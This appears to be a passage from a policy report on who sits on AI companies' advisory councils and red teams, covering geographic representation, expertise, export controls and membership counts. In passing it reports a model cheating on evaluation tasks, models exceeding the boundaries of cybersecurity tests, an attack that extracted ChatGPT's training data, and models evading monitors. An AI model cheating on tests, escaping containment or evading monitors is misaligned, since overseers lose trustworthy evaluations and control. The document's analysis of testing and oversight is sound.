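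A ledger would also not show whether the change was worth making. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations in Montreal helped to retrain an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. In a later workshop, residents preferred the retrained model's pictures in 700 judgments and the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The participants had changed the model, but residents had no preference in more than half of the judgments.

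Control of the agenda and the right to dissent are the most informative signs, because both can work against the company's interests. Pay and fixed terms are easier to grant, and a company can still abolish a panel whose members have fixed terms, as some social media platforms have done with their councils. The signs also depend on one another. The right to speak publicly is of little use to members who were shown nothing before launch, or whose confidentiality agreements cover what they were shown.

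### Persuasion, publicity and accountability

A panel could fail all six tests and still change a decision, because a company may follow advice that doesn't bind it. The company wants to avoid a product that fails, and an outsider may point out something it had missed. Employees can also use outside advice in internal arguments. Nearly all of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as mediators between management and the people their systems affect.

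But eight of the ten said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and nearly half said that the hard part was getting colleagues to act on it. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The possibility of persuasion therefore answers the critics well when the advice costs little to follow, such as rewording a warning, but poorly when it means giving up a profitable launch.

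Defenders of panels can argue that publicity pushes companies to follow even costly advice. If people know that a company overruled its own advisers and harm follows, the company will look reckless. An interviewee who had warned management of risks to a vulnerable group described management's attitude: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Similarly, Feffer and colleagues report that researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data, and that OpenAI changed the product only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. But one interviewee and one attack are thin evidence, and OpenAI may already have been working on the fix.

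Publicity also works only if advisers' objections become public. They sometimes do, as in the dispute over OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. But Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements can stop a company's own red teamers from raising concerns publicly, and outside advisers often sign similar terms. This reply relies on a right to dissent publicly that many advisers lack, so part of the critique holds.

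The most serious reply is that if advisers were given authority, the obvious cure for tokenism, someone would have to hold them to account. Suppose the twelve psychologists could veto the companion chatbot. No user elected them, and they would lose nothing if they blocked a product that would have helped millions of people. Birhane and colleagues make much of this argument themselves, writing that decision-makers in a democracy answer to citizens and that exercises that private companies convene "cannot stand in for democratic politics". *The Right to AI* calls for communities to have real power, but accepts that legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

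This is a strong case against a general veto but a weaker one against smaller powers. A panel that could delay a launch by a month or demand a written answer would gain leverage without having the final say. Mushkani suggests "capability vouchers", which would let authorised members of a community pause one function of a system within a set boundary, such as a city that has adopted it. Residents could at least identify the people responsible and complain to them. The idea is harder to apply to a chatbot that works the same way in every country, because a pause requested by a few people could affect everyone. Courts and regulators can also bind a company, and the public has established ways to challenge their decisions.

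### Panels drawn from one country

The critique applies to any panel without authority, wherever its members come from. If a company picks and briefs its advisers and may ignore them, eight professors from California have no more authority than eight people from eight countries. The critique is therefore not a reason to keep a panel narrow, and a company cannot answer it by adding members from more countries.

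Geography may still affect how much the lack of authority matters. If the findings from experiments on women's representation also hold for nationality, a panel from many countries reassures the public more than a panel from one, so a company that ignores its advice gains more trust it has not earned. Advisers also differ in what they can do when a company ignores them. A professor at Stanford can call a senator's office or a reporter whom the company's executives read. A professor in Lusaka on the same panel with the same contract probably has fewer such options, and so depends more on the formal rights that most panels do not give their members.

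## The case for choosing advisers by subject expertise

One view is that a company choosing advisers should first consider what they know. Before releasing a model, the company has to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, or could escape human control. On this view, the company should recruit the people best able to answer these questions, and their countries matter only if the answers vary by country.

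### The argument at its strongest

Technical questions about the gravest risks mostly have the same answer everywhere. A method for growing a virus works or fails the same way in Boston and Dhaka, and a flaw in a common operating system is the same in both places. If a company gives its only virologist's seat to a lawyer from an unrepresented country, the panel becomes more representative but less able to judge whether the method would work.

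The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Google and OpenAI, reports a scarcity of experts who combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out what a model can do. A biologist would notice that a test about dangerous pathogens measures only ordinary microbiology, but might not notice that the testers had set the model up badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much the set-up matters. When Britain's AI Security Institute let models process ten times as much text during simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by up to 59%, so an assessor who stopped early would have underestimated the danger. Assessors can also overestimate a model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after finding that the model had cheated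 on some of them.

The pool of qualified advisers may also be shrinking. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, point out that judging a model's answers takes more knowledge as the model improves. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biologists a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. The biologists tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

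Less specialised testers have tended to stay with easier problems. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced red teams, which typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, concentrated on harms that were quick to produce and could leave harder ones untested. Experts explored risks in more detail, but they also had more time, with two of the exercises lasting six or seven months. None of the exercises gave a crowd similar resources, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from skill and how much from time.

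Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small, because a tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards could help criminals by publishing it too soon. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models at two outside partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. A company has good reason to restrict such work to testers who can contain the model.

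American export law adds a further constraint. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that sharing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A month later, S&P Global (2026) described the controls as temporary.

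### How OpenAI and Google have put it

In OpenAI's 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing a red team to suit the goals and subjects of the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and biased depictions of people.

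This version of the argument leaves plenty of room for geography. Ahmad and colleagues list location and language among the characteristics to consider, and they treat knowledge of regional politics and culture as expertise, alongside law and medicine. The range of voices and accents among the red teamers who tested GPT-4o's speech features also helped OpenAI build later tests. A supporter of wider panels could accept all of this and still object to an earlier step, in which OpenAI's own staff generally make the first choice of subjects to test. Outside testers can extend the list, but that first choice also determines whom the company invites.

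Feffer and colleagues analysed the comments on AI testing that NIST, the US standards agency, received in February 2024. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how to judge feasibility. Intel preferred to start with AI specialists and professional red teamers and add experts from other fields as needed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted domain experts to take part, along with red teamers who were representative of a system's expected users. Google's comments give little support to choosing advisers by expertise, since its caution applied to outside experts wherever they worked.

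Later industry statements favour outside experts more, though still on technical grounds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", by people whose expertise suits the risk. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report what claim they tested, which tools the model had and how they checked for cheating, but makes no recommendation about where evaluators should come from.

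### Other ways to learn about cultures

People who put expertise first can agree that culture matters and still argue that panel seats are a poor way to learn about it. A survey can show how common a reaction is, which a single adviser cannot. Tests in several languages can be cheap, as Gaikwad's experiment showed. Employees in Lagos or Jakarta can answer questions every day, and the company can give them information it would keep from an outsider. OpenAI already separates some of these tasks, holding public consultations on model behaviour alongside its technical testing.

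These substitutes also have gaps. Surveys and translated tests mostly cover subjects the company has already thought of. Local employees may notice new problems, but they depend on the company for their salaries and can't easily criticise it in public. An adviser who flies in twice a year would fill these gaps poorly. The argument is therefore a good reason not to add one or two seats to a small council, but a poor reason not to pay a large network of local testers.

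### Questions that only look independent of place

Ahmad and colleagues suggest planning each test around the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The argument for choosing advisers by expertise is strongest on "risks of what", because victims and attackers differ more from place to place. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that every method of testing for misuse builds in assumptions about the attacker. For example, a tester who assumes that suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA may overlook an attacker in a country where they don't.

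| Subject | What stays the same | What varies by place |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Whether a recipe works | What an attacker can buy, and how soon doctors would notice an outbreak |
| Cyberattack | Whether code exploits a flaw | How many hospitals still run the flawed software |
| Loss of human control | Whether a model can evade its monitors | Little, apart from the languages the monitors handle |
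| Mental health crises | Some signs of immediate danger | Which helplines exist, and whether calling the police is safe |
| Elections | The harm of giving voters a false polling date | Who may vote, and which rumours have led to violence before |
| Religion | The medical risk of fasting with diabetes | Whether the user's community accepts exemptions for the sick |
| Persuasion | How to measure a change of opinion | Which arguments work, and what people regard as manipulation |

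Mental health is easy to misclassify as a subject where the same expertise applies in every country, because psychiatry is a medical specialty with international textbooks. A psychiatrist in Boston may recognise that a user is suicidal and recommend calling the police. In a country where attempted suicide is a crime, that advice could get the user arrested.

Feffer and colleagues sort risks differently. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, as with leaks of private data, and "dissentive" if they don't, as with hate speech. Of the 104 research papers in their 2024 review, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Technical skill can't settle a disagreement about what counts as hateful, so much of this research needed more than technical experts. But the count covers published research, and companies may divide their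 own testing differently. The two categories also don't match the table's distinction. Feffer and colleagues class bomb-making instructions as dissentive because some people would accept them in some contexts, but it takes an engineer to judge whether the bomb would explode.

### Shared employers and shared blind spots

In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon says it chose its outside testers partly because they had worked or were working for other AI developers. They include Deloitte and Nemesys Insights, which Bloomfield and colleagues also name as examples of the testers that major AI companies regularly use. Experience is a sensible criterion, but if every company applies it, the same few firms will keep getting the work.

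This matters because a second opinion is worth less when both experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two assessors has a probability *q* of missing a danger, and their mistakes have a correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). The chance that both miss it is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

If each assessor has a 20% chance (*q*) of missing the danger, both miss it 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent. Both miss it 12% of the time if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and 20% of the time if it is 1, so in that last case the second assessor adds nothing.

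Recruiting advisers from more countries might not make their mistakes less correlated. A Briton and a Brazilian who trained at the same firm could easily make the same mistakes, while a hospital microbiologist and a former weapons inspector, both from California, might not. Keeping tests secret makes shared mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the tests' quality.

Experts may also have reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to a model can help red teamers in their own research or business. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the AI industry. Such rules reduce conflicts of interest, but two independent auditors can still have learned the same methods.

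### What secrecy can explain

Export law makes it harder to choose advisers by expertise, because it restricts people by nationality, whatever their skill. Bloomfield and colleagues object to the present rules because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and a company that limits testing to Americans gets worse tests. Companies need no licence under Commerce Department rules to share some biological technology with nationals of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The group includes most Western allies but not Kenya, so a company may find it easier to consult a Canadian than an equally skilled Kenyan. Separate State Department rules on military technology require permission to share it with almost any foreigner.

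Licensing delays are a better excuse for a hurried test than for a standing council, because both departments can issue authorisations that last several years, and a company could apply for one before the council first meets.

Many panels handle no secrets. A council on national security, such as Anthropic's, may need members with security clearances, but a panel that discusses how a chatbot should comfort a grieving user does not. Export rules also generally exempt published information. The June 2026 order was unusual because it covered access to the models themselves. While it applied, a foreign adviser would have needed a licence to try them, even on harmless questions.

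Even secret work can include people from several countries. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors working on company premises or on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that technical, legal and physical safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the most demanding audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. They think these audits may require both security clearances and representation from more than one country, presumably because neither government would trust a team drawn only from the other.

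### Where the three positions part

Much of the dispute disappears if knowledge of a place counts as expertise. Both sides can then agree that a virologist should assess a virus and a Yoruba speaker should assess answers in Yoruba, but they still disagree on four points.

| Question | Wider panels | Authority before membership | Expertise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should decide what to test? | People from many places, who may notice missing harms | The people affected, with power to set the agenda | The company, with advice from specialists |
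| Does being affected by a system entitle people to a say? | Yes, even if they have no special knowledge | Yes, and a say without power is not enough | Not to a seat; a company can learn their views in other ways |
| Who should get the last free seat? | Someone from an unrepresented country | It matters little if the panel has no power | The most useful specialist still missing |
| Is advice worth having if the company can ignore it? | Yes, if it reveals overlooked harms | Sometimes, but it may also give the company undeserved credibility | Yes, if it is accurate |

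Evidence can help decide who should fill a panel's last free seat, because researchers can compare what testers from different backgrounds find. Companies' records can show how often they follow non-binding advice. Neither kind of evidence would settle the moral question of whether being affected by a system entitles people to a say in it.

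## Who sits on AI companies' advisory councils

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that AI companies draw their advisers from very few countries. Anyone can check this for panels whose members' names and employers are public. The table counts members by the country of the institution they work for, or last led if they have retired. It divides the American share of members by 4.2%, the US share of world population. The table gives a range where a member has posts in two countries or an employer whose country is unclear.

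| Panel | Date of list | Members | At US institutions | At other institutions | US share | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council | March 2019 | 8 | 4 | Britain 2, South Africa 1, Hong Kong 1 | 50% | 12 |
| Meta Advisory Group | 2024 | 4 | 2–3 | Canada 1, unclear 1 | 50–75% | 12–18 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission | April 2025 | 5 | 5 | None | 100% | 24 |
| OpenAI's well-being council | October 2025 | 8 | 6–7 | Britain 1, unclear 1 | 75–88% | 18–21 |
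| The same council | June 2026 | 6 | 5–6 | Unclear 1 | 83–100% | 20–24 |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence | September 2026 | 9 | 4–5 | Europe 4–5 | 44–56% | 11–13 |

American institutions have 24 times their proportional share of members on OpenAI's nonprofit commission, the highest ratio possible, and more than ten times their share even in the mathematics group. Only Google's council, which never met, had members at institutions known to be outside North America and Europe.

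All these panels advised American companies, so their makeup is not evidence about Mistral, in France, or Chinese developers, whose advisers may come from quite different places.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its eight-member council on well-being and AI in October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names all eight members. Most work at American universities. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* places their institutions in Boston, Atlanta, Palo Alto and Evanston, near Chicago. Robert Ross, a physician, used to run the California Endowment, a health foundation. Only Andrew Przybylski, of the University of Oxford, clearly works outside the United States. Mathilde Cerioli is the chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children, but OpenAI didn't say which country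 the nonprofit is in.

By June 2026, the same announcement listed only six people. Przybylski was missing, as was Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist at Stanford. OpenAI had kept the original date, called the six "this initial group" and didn't explain the change. The edit alone doesn't show whether the two resigned, finished an agreed term or asked OpenAI to remove their names. The published list no longer includes a psychiatrist or anyone known to work outside the United States.

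Some members had already advised OpenAI on its notice to parents of teenagers in distress. Psychologists in Boston know a great deal about teenagers in distress, but some of the problems with such a notice vary by country. About a fifth of South African children live with neither parent, so a notice worded for a mother or father may reach a grandmother or an aunt. Where gay sex is a crime, a teenager in distress over a same-sex relationship may have more to fear from whoever reads the notice. The council may well have raised both problems, since researchers can know about places where they don't work.

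The council overrepresents the United States relative to ChatGPT's users, though by less than it does relative to the world's population. At least five of the six people listed in June 2026, or 83%, were at American institutions. Even if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States used ChatGPT every week, they would make up at most 38% of its more than 900 million weekly users. The US share of the council is therefore at least about 2.2 times the US share of users (0.83 ÷ 0.38), and the true ratio is higher because many Americans don't use ChatGPT.

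### The Global Physician Network

OpenAI also takes advice on mental health from its much larger Global Physician Network. In October 2025 the company said the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. It may be far more representative than the council, but a network with those totals could still draw most of its members from a few countries.

If 240 members worked in the United States and one worked in each of 59 other countries, the 299 members would cover 60 countries, but the United States would have a parity ratio of about 19, much like the council's. With five members in each country, the American ratio would be 0.4. "Have practised in" is also a loose criterion. A doctor who trained in Manila and moved to Chicago twenty years ago adds the Philippines to the total, but may not know which crisis lines a teenager in Manila can call today.

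Even one doctor in Ghana can help catch overlooked harms by warning OpenAI that an answer gives advice that would be dangerous there, but only if someone shows the doctor the answer. Only some of the doctors in OpenAI's network work on model behaviour and policy, so the countries represented in that group matter more than the network's total of 60 countries.

### The nonprofit commission

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) appointed four advisers to a commission on its charitable work. They were Ross, who later joined the well-being council; Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former publisher of the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión*; and Jack Oliver, an investor and lawyer who co-chaired an anti-poverty campaign. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, convened the group.

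These five differ a good deal in profession and background, but all built their careers in the United States, and all except Oliver largely in California. Zingale had also worked at the foundation that Ross ran. This doesn't make them poor advisers on Californian charities, but it is what one would expect if a company recruits through people it already knows.

OpenAI promised that the work would help with "urgent global challenges", but the only place it singled out for consultation was its home state, California. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggests that the commission may have had less to do with philanthropy than with winning public support for OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. This could explain the focus on California, because the state's attorney general had a say in that plan and people respected in Sacramento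 were better placed to help with it than people respected abroad.

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) consulted widely, though within one country. It told the board that it had spent three months talking to more than 500 people and 100 organisations, including unions, businesses, churches and civil rights groups. It said these institutions "represent over 7 million Americans". That is about 2% of the country, and the commission uses "represent" loosely. A union's members have authorised it to negotiate their wages, but they may never have discussed what OpenAI should do with its money.

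Americans are a reasonable comparison population if OpenAI's nonprofit spends mainly in the United States, and the commission's ratio is then 1 instead of 24. If the nonprofit spends on global problems, most of the people it hopes to help had nobody from their country on the commission.

Sam Altman had already co-founded an AI Ethics Council in December 2023 with John Hope Bryant, who runs the charity Operation HOPE. Bryant Group Ventures says the council's members include civil rights activists, clergy and presidents of historically Black colleges, and that it aims to give "traditionally underrepresented communities" a voice in AI. The council is a project of the two founders and does not appear to be an OpenAI panel. Like the nonprofit commission, it addresses inequality inside the United States, where an organiser can assemble people of many races, classes and faiths without inviting anyone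 from abroad.

### The mathematics group

Roughly half the members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) are American, about the same share as on Google's council. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, 2026, reports that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wanted advice on how to release the results and approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join.

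Four or five of the group's nine members work in the United States, depending on whether one counts Camillo De Lellis, who has one post in New Jersey and another in Italy. The other four are Nikhil Srivastava, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. François Charles works in Paris, Ulrike Tillmann in Oxford and Cambridge, Timothy Gowers in Paris and Cambridge, and Martin Hairer in Lausanne and London. No member is affiliated with an institution in China, India or Japan, which all have large mathematical communities.

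World population is a debatable basis for comparison, since the group advises on matters that mainly concern research mathematicians. A ratio based on where they work would probably be lower. But by either measure, mathematicians in Asia, Africa and Latin America have no seat in the group.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that its nine members "clearly don't form a representative sample" of mathematicians' opinions, and that AI companies can ignore them. Hairer joined anyway, partly because nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a statement calling on AI companies to address the harm to mathematics, and refusing to talk when a company finally asked would have looked hypocritical. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied that the companies could easily have hired academics long before if they had cared about scholarly standards.

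In other respects the group is unusually independent. Hairer reports that its members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group. Wood said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group would advise any AI company that needed help. It published its recommendations eight days after the announcement.

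AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use, the practice that had prompted OpenAI's request. If companies continue, it asks them to release significant results quickly, cite earlier work, publish the prompts and the estimated cost, and report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also asks them to pay for efforts to understand proofs that no human yet understands, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money. More than 600 people answered the group's call for comments, and the group says "a clear plurality" of them supported its recommendations.

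AGMAI was advising on credit, access and money, where geography can matter even though a mathematical proof is equally valid everywhere. A mathematician in Lagos may have less access to expensive models than one at Stanford, and may live far from any nonprofit that funds mathematical research. Respondents from Nigeria could have raised this through the comment form, but they had no vote on the final text.

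### OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council

Some companies' advisory bodies are made up of employees, such as Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI ethics. OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is harder to classify. In autumn 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council and two of the company's safety committees. The letter describes all three bodies as having "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but it does not identify the council's members or show whether they come from outside the company.

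The council could matter more than any panel in the table if its members are outsiders with real oversight. If they are staff or directors, it is part of OpenAI's management and falls outside the comparison.

### Anthropic's national security council

Anthropic launched its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. The council has eleven members and is meant to guide the use of Anthropic's models in American defence and government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. Reuters reported that the members were former senators and former senior officials of the Defense, Energy and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies. These descriptions suggest that all the members are American. The council is not in the table because the reports describe members by career and do not give each member's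 present employer.

The council's American membership is easy to defend because the council deals with American agencies, some of its work may require security clearances, and former officials know how departments buy software. Tom's Hardware also described the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market, and a former senator's contacts may help more with that than technical knowledge.

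The defence is weaker for the council's second aim. According to Reuters, Anthropic also wanted closer ties with allied governments, and a retired official from London or Tokyo would know more about those governments than a retired American senator. There is also a moral objection. American forces operate abroad, so many of the people whom military uses of AI could harm live in other countries. Under the legitimacy argument, they have a strong claim to be heard, but it is hard to imagine any company giving them a seat on such a council.

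### Religious variety and geographic variety

Anthropic has sought a much wider range of views on how its model, Claude, should behave. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions may inform Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. One discussion has already led to an experiment with the model.

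Anthropic's account does not name the participants or give their number or countries, so it is unknown how many came from outside the United States. Participants from fifteen traditions could come from fifteen countries or all live near San Francisco.

In 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions* names five religious bodies that also attended: the Sikh Coalition, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, the Latter-day Saints, the New York Board of Rabbis and the Hindu Temple Society of North America. Although they span four religions, all five have their headquarters in the United States. This list cannot be used as a record of who attended Anthropic's own meetings, which had begun with 15 Christian leaders, because Gizmodo could not establish whether the roundtable was part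 of the same programme.

Leaders of the same religion may have different concerns about AI depending on where they live. More than nine in ten of the world's Hindus live in India, where they are the large majority, but in New York they are a small minority. A Hindu leader in Queens may worry that a chatbot misrepresents the faith to people who know nothing about it. One in Uttar Pradesh may care more about how it answers questions on caste or a disputed temple site. Sikhs are also a minority in the United States but a majority in the Indian state of Punjab.

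The location of an organization's headquarters can also understate its representative's knowledge of other countries. The Latter-day Saints run their church from Utah, but most of its members live outside the United States, and a representative who had spent years with congregations in Brazil could bring a good deal of knowledge to a council.

The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, the Swiss nonprofit that organised the roundtable, plans further events in China, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. These could add geographic variety if local clergy attend and the companies send people who work on the models. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley had been naive to expect universal ethical principles. If Chowdhury is right, it matters a good deal which countries' believers the companies meet.

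### Meta's investors and Google's cancelled council

Meta drew criticism in 2024 over its four-member advisory group. Nordot lists the members as Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify; and the investors Nat Friedman and Charlie Songhurst. Meta's managers occasionally consult them on technology and product plans. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, objected that all four were white men from the technology business and that none came from civil society.

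By nationality, though, this is one of the more international panels. Collison is Irish, Lütke was born in Germany and moved to Canada, Songhurst is British, and only Friedman is American by birth. Counting by birthplace gives the United States 25% of the seats and a parity ratio of 6, half the lowest ratio possible when counting by employer. This does little to answer Škopac, whose complaint was about similar experience. Four technology founders and investors may agree on most business questions wherever they were born. Meta asked the group about commercial strategy, and a company might reasonably want advice on that from people who have built large companies, but such advice is not a check on how Meta's AI treats users in Indonesia.

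The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google tried to set up in 2019, was the most geographically varied of the panels with public member lists. Its members included Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa, and De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Two of the other members worked at British universities and four at American institutions. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a report on the discussions.

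Google cancelled the council after nine days, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of its American members, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another American had declined to serve before the cancellation.

A company planning a broader panel could run into the same problem, although geography did not cause the collapse. Views on homosexuality and transgender people that Google's employees found unacceptable are common in many of the countries that advisory panels leave out. A company that recruits advisers from those countries may have to choose between people who share its employees' values and people who hold views common in their own country. Choosing only people who share its employees' values would improve the parity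 ratio but leave out many of the opinions that made the country worth consulting.

DeepMind, the London laboratory now part of Google, named six outside fellows to its ethics unit in 2017. One was Christiana Figueres, a Costa Rican diplomat who had led the United Nations' climate secretariat.

### The planned standards authority

The three leading American developers now want to create a body with more power than any of these panels. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

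Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the proposed authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The September reports named no members, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. The authority's enforcement powers were also undecided.

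The planned standards body has no members yet, but there is already a dispute over who should join. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez agrees that AI needs rules and says that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere competes with these laboratories and would benefit commercially from a seat, but Gomez's complaint describes the risk fairly. A small developer that had no part in writing a testing standard might find that only the largest companies can afford to meet it.

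FINRA's rules offer a partial remedy because they reserve some board seats for small firms, but they offer little help with geography. FINRA oversees firms that do business in the United States, so a board of Americans suits it well enough, while a standard for testing ChatGPT would affect users in more than a hundred countries. The day before Altman called at the UN Security Council for common standards, 21 countries and the European Union had asked for international oversight of the most advanced AI. An industry body with a few foreign directors would not meet that request.

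If the authority that certifies auditors required experience with American laboratories, few assessors in Nairobi or São Paulo could qualify, and every company that relied on its list would have the same geographic gap.

### How far the charge of narrowness holds

Geographic narrowness and dependence on the company are separate faults, and a panel can have one without the other.

| Panel | Who chose the members | What it can do | Whether its advice is public |
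|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council | Google | Advise, had it met | Google planned a report |
| Meta Advisory Group | Meta | Advise when managers ask | Unclear |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission | OpenAI | Report to the board | Yes |
| Anthropic's national security council | Anthropic | Advise on government uses | Unclear |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Advise, with OpenAI deciding | Only what OpenAI shares |
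| AGMAI | The mathematicians, some of whom OpenAI had approached | Advise any AI company | Yes |
| Anthropic's religious dialogues | Anthropic | Discuss, with no formal role | Only what Anthropic shares |

All members of AGMAI, the most independent of these panels, work in Europe or the United States. Google's council had members in Africa and Asia, but Google dissolved it at will.

The published lists support the charge that the panels are geographically unrepresentative. The panels formed since 2024 have 24 seats whose holders' institutions have a clear location, and none of those institutions is in Africa, Asia or Latin America. This is more likely because companies recruit people they know, and perhaps people who can easily get to a meeting in California, than because qualified people are scarce in those regions. If 5% of all suitable experts worked there and companies had filled the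 seats at random, they would have had a 29% chance of picking nobody from there, so the lists would be unremarkable. The chance would be 8% if the share were 10%, and about 0.5% if it were 20%. For child psychology, philanthropy and mathematics, 5% seems much too low an estimate.

This conclusion applies to small councils, which cannot represent the whole world, whoever sits on them. The physician network and the religious dialogues involve more people, and either group could be much more varied than the councils or just as American. OpenAI could show which is true of its physicians by publishing how many now practise in each country, and Anthropic could publish the same counts for the people in its dialogues without naming any of them.

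## Who red-teams AI models, and whether their background changes what is found

An advisory council has room for about ten people, but a red team can include hundreds, so it could draw on many more countries. Even so, some of the best-documented red teams have come entirely from the United States. How much this matters depends on whether people from different backgrounds find different faults, as advocates of large networks of local testers assume. Several experiments are relevant, but none cleanly compares testers from different countries.

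### How developers have recruited red teamers

Anthropic's 2022 red team consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Anthropic found most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that the workers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Only 115 of them answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic, although nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic. About two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the national share.

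Even these figures overstate the variety, because about 50 people made about 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Anthropic had collected the data anonymously, so it could not check whether the workers' backgrounds affected what they found.

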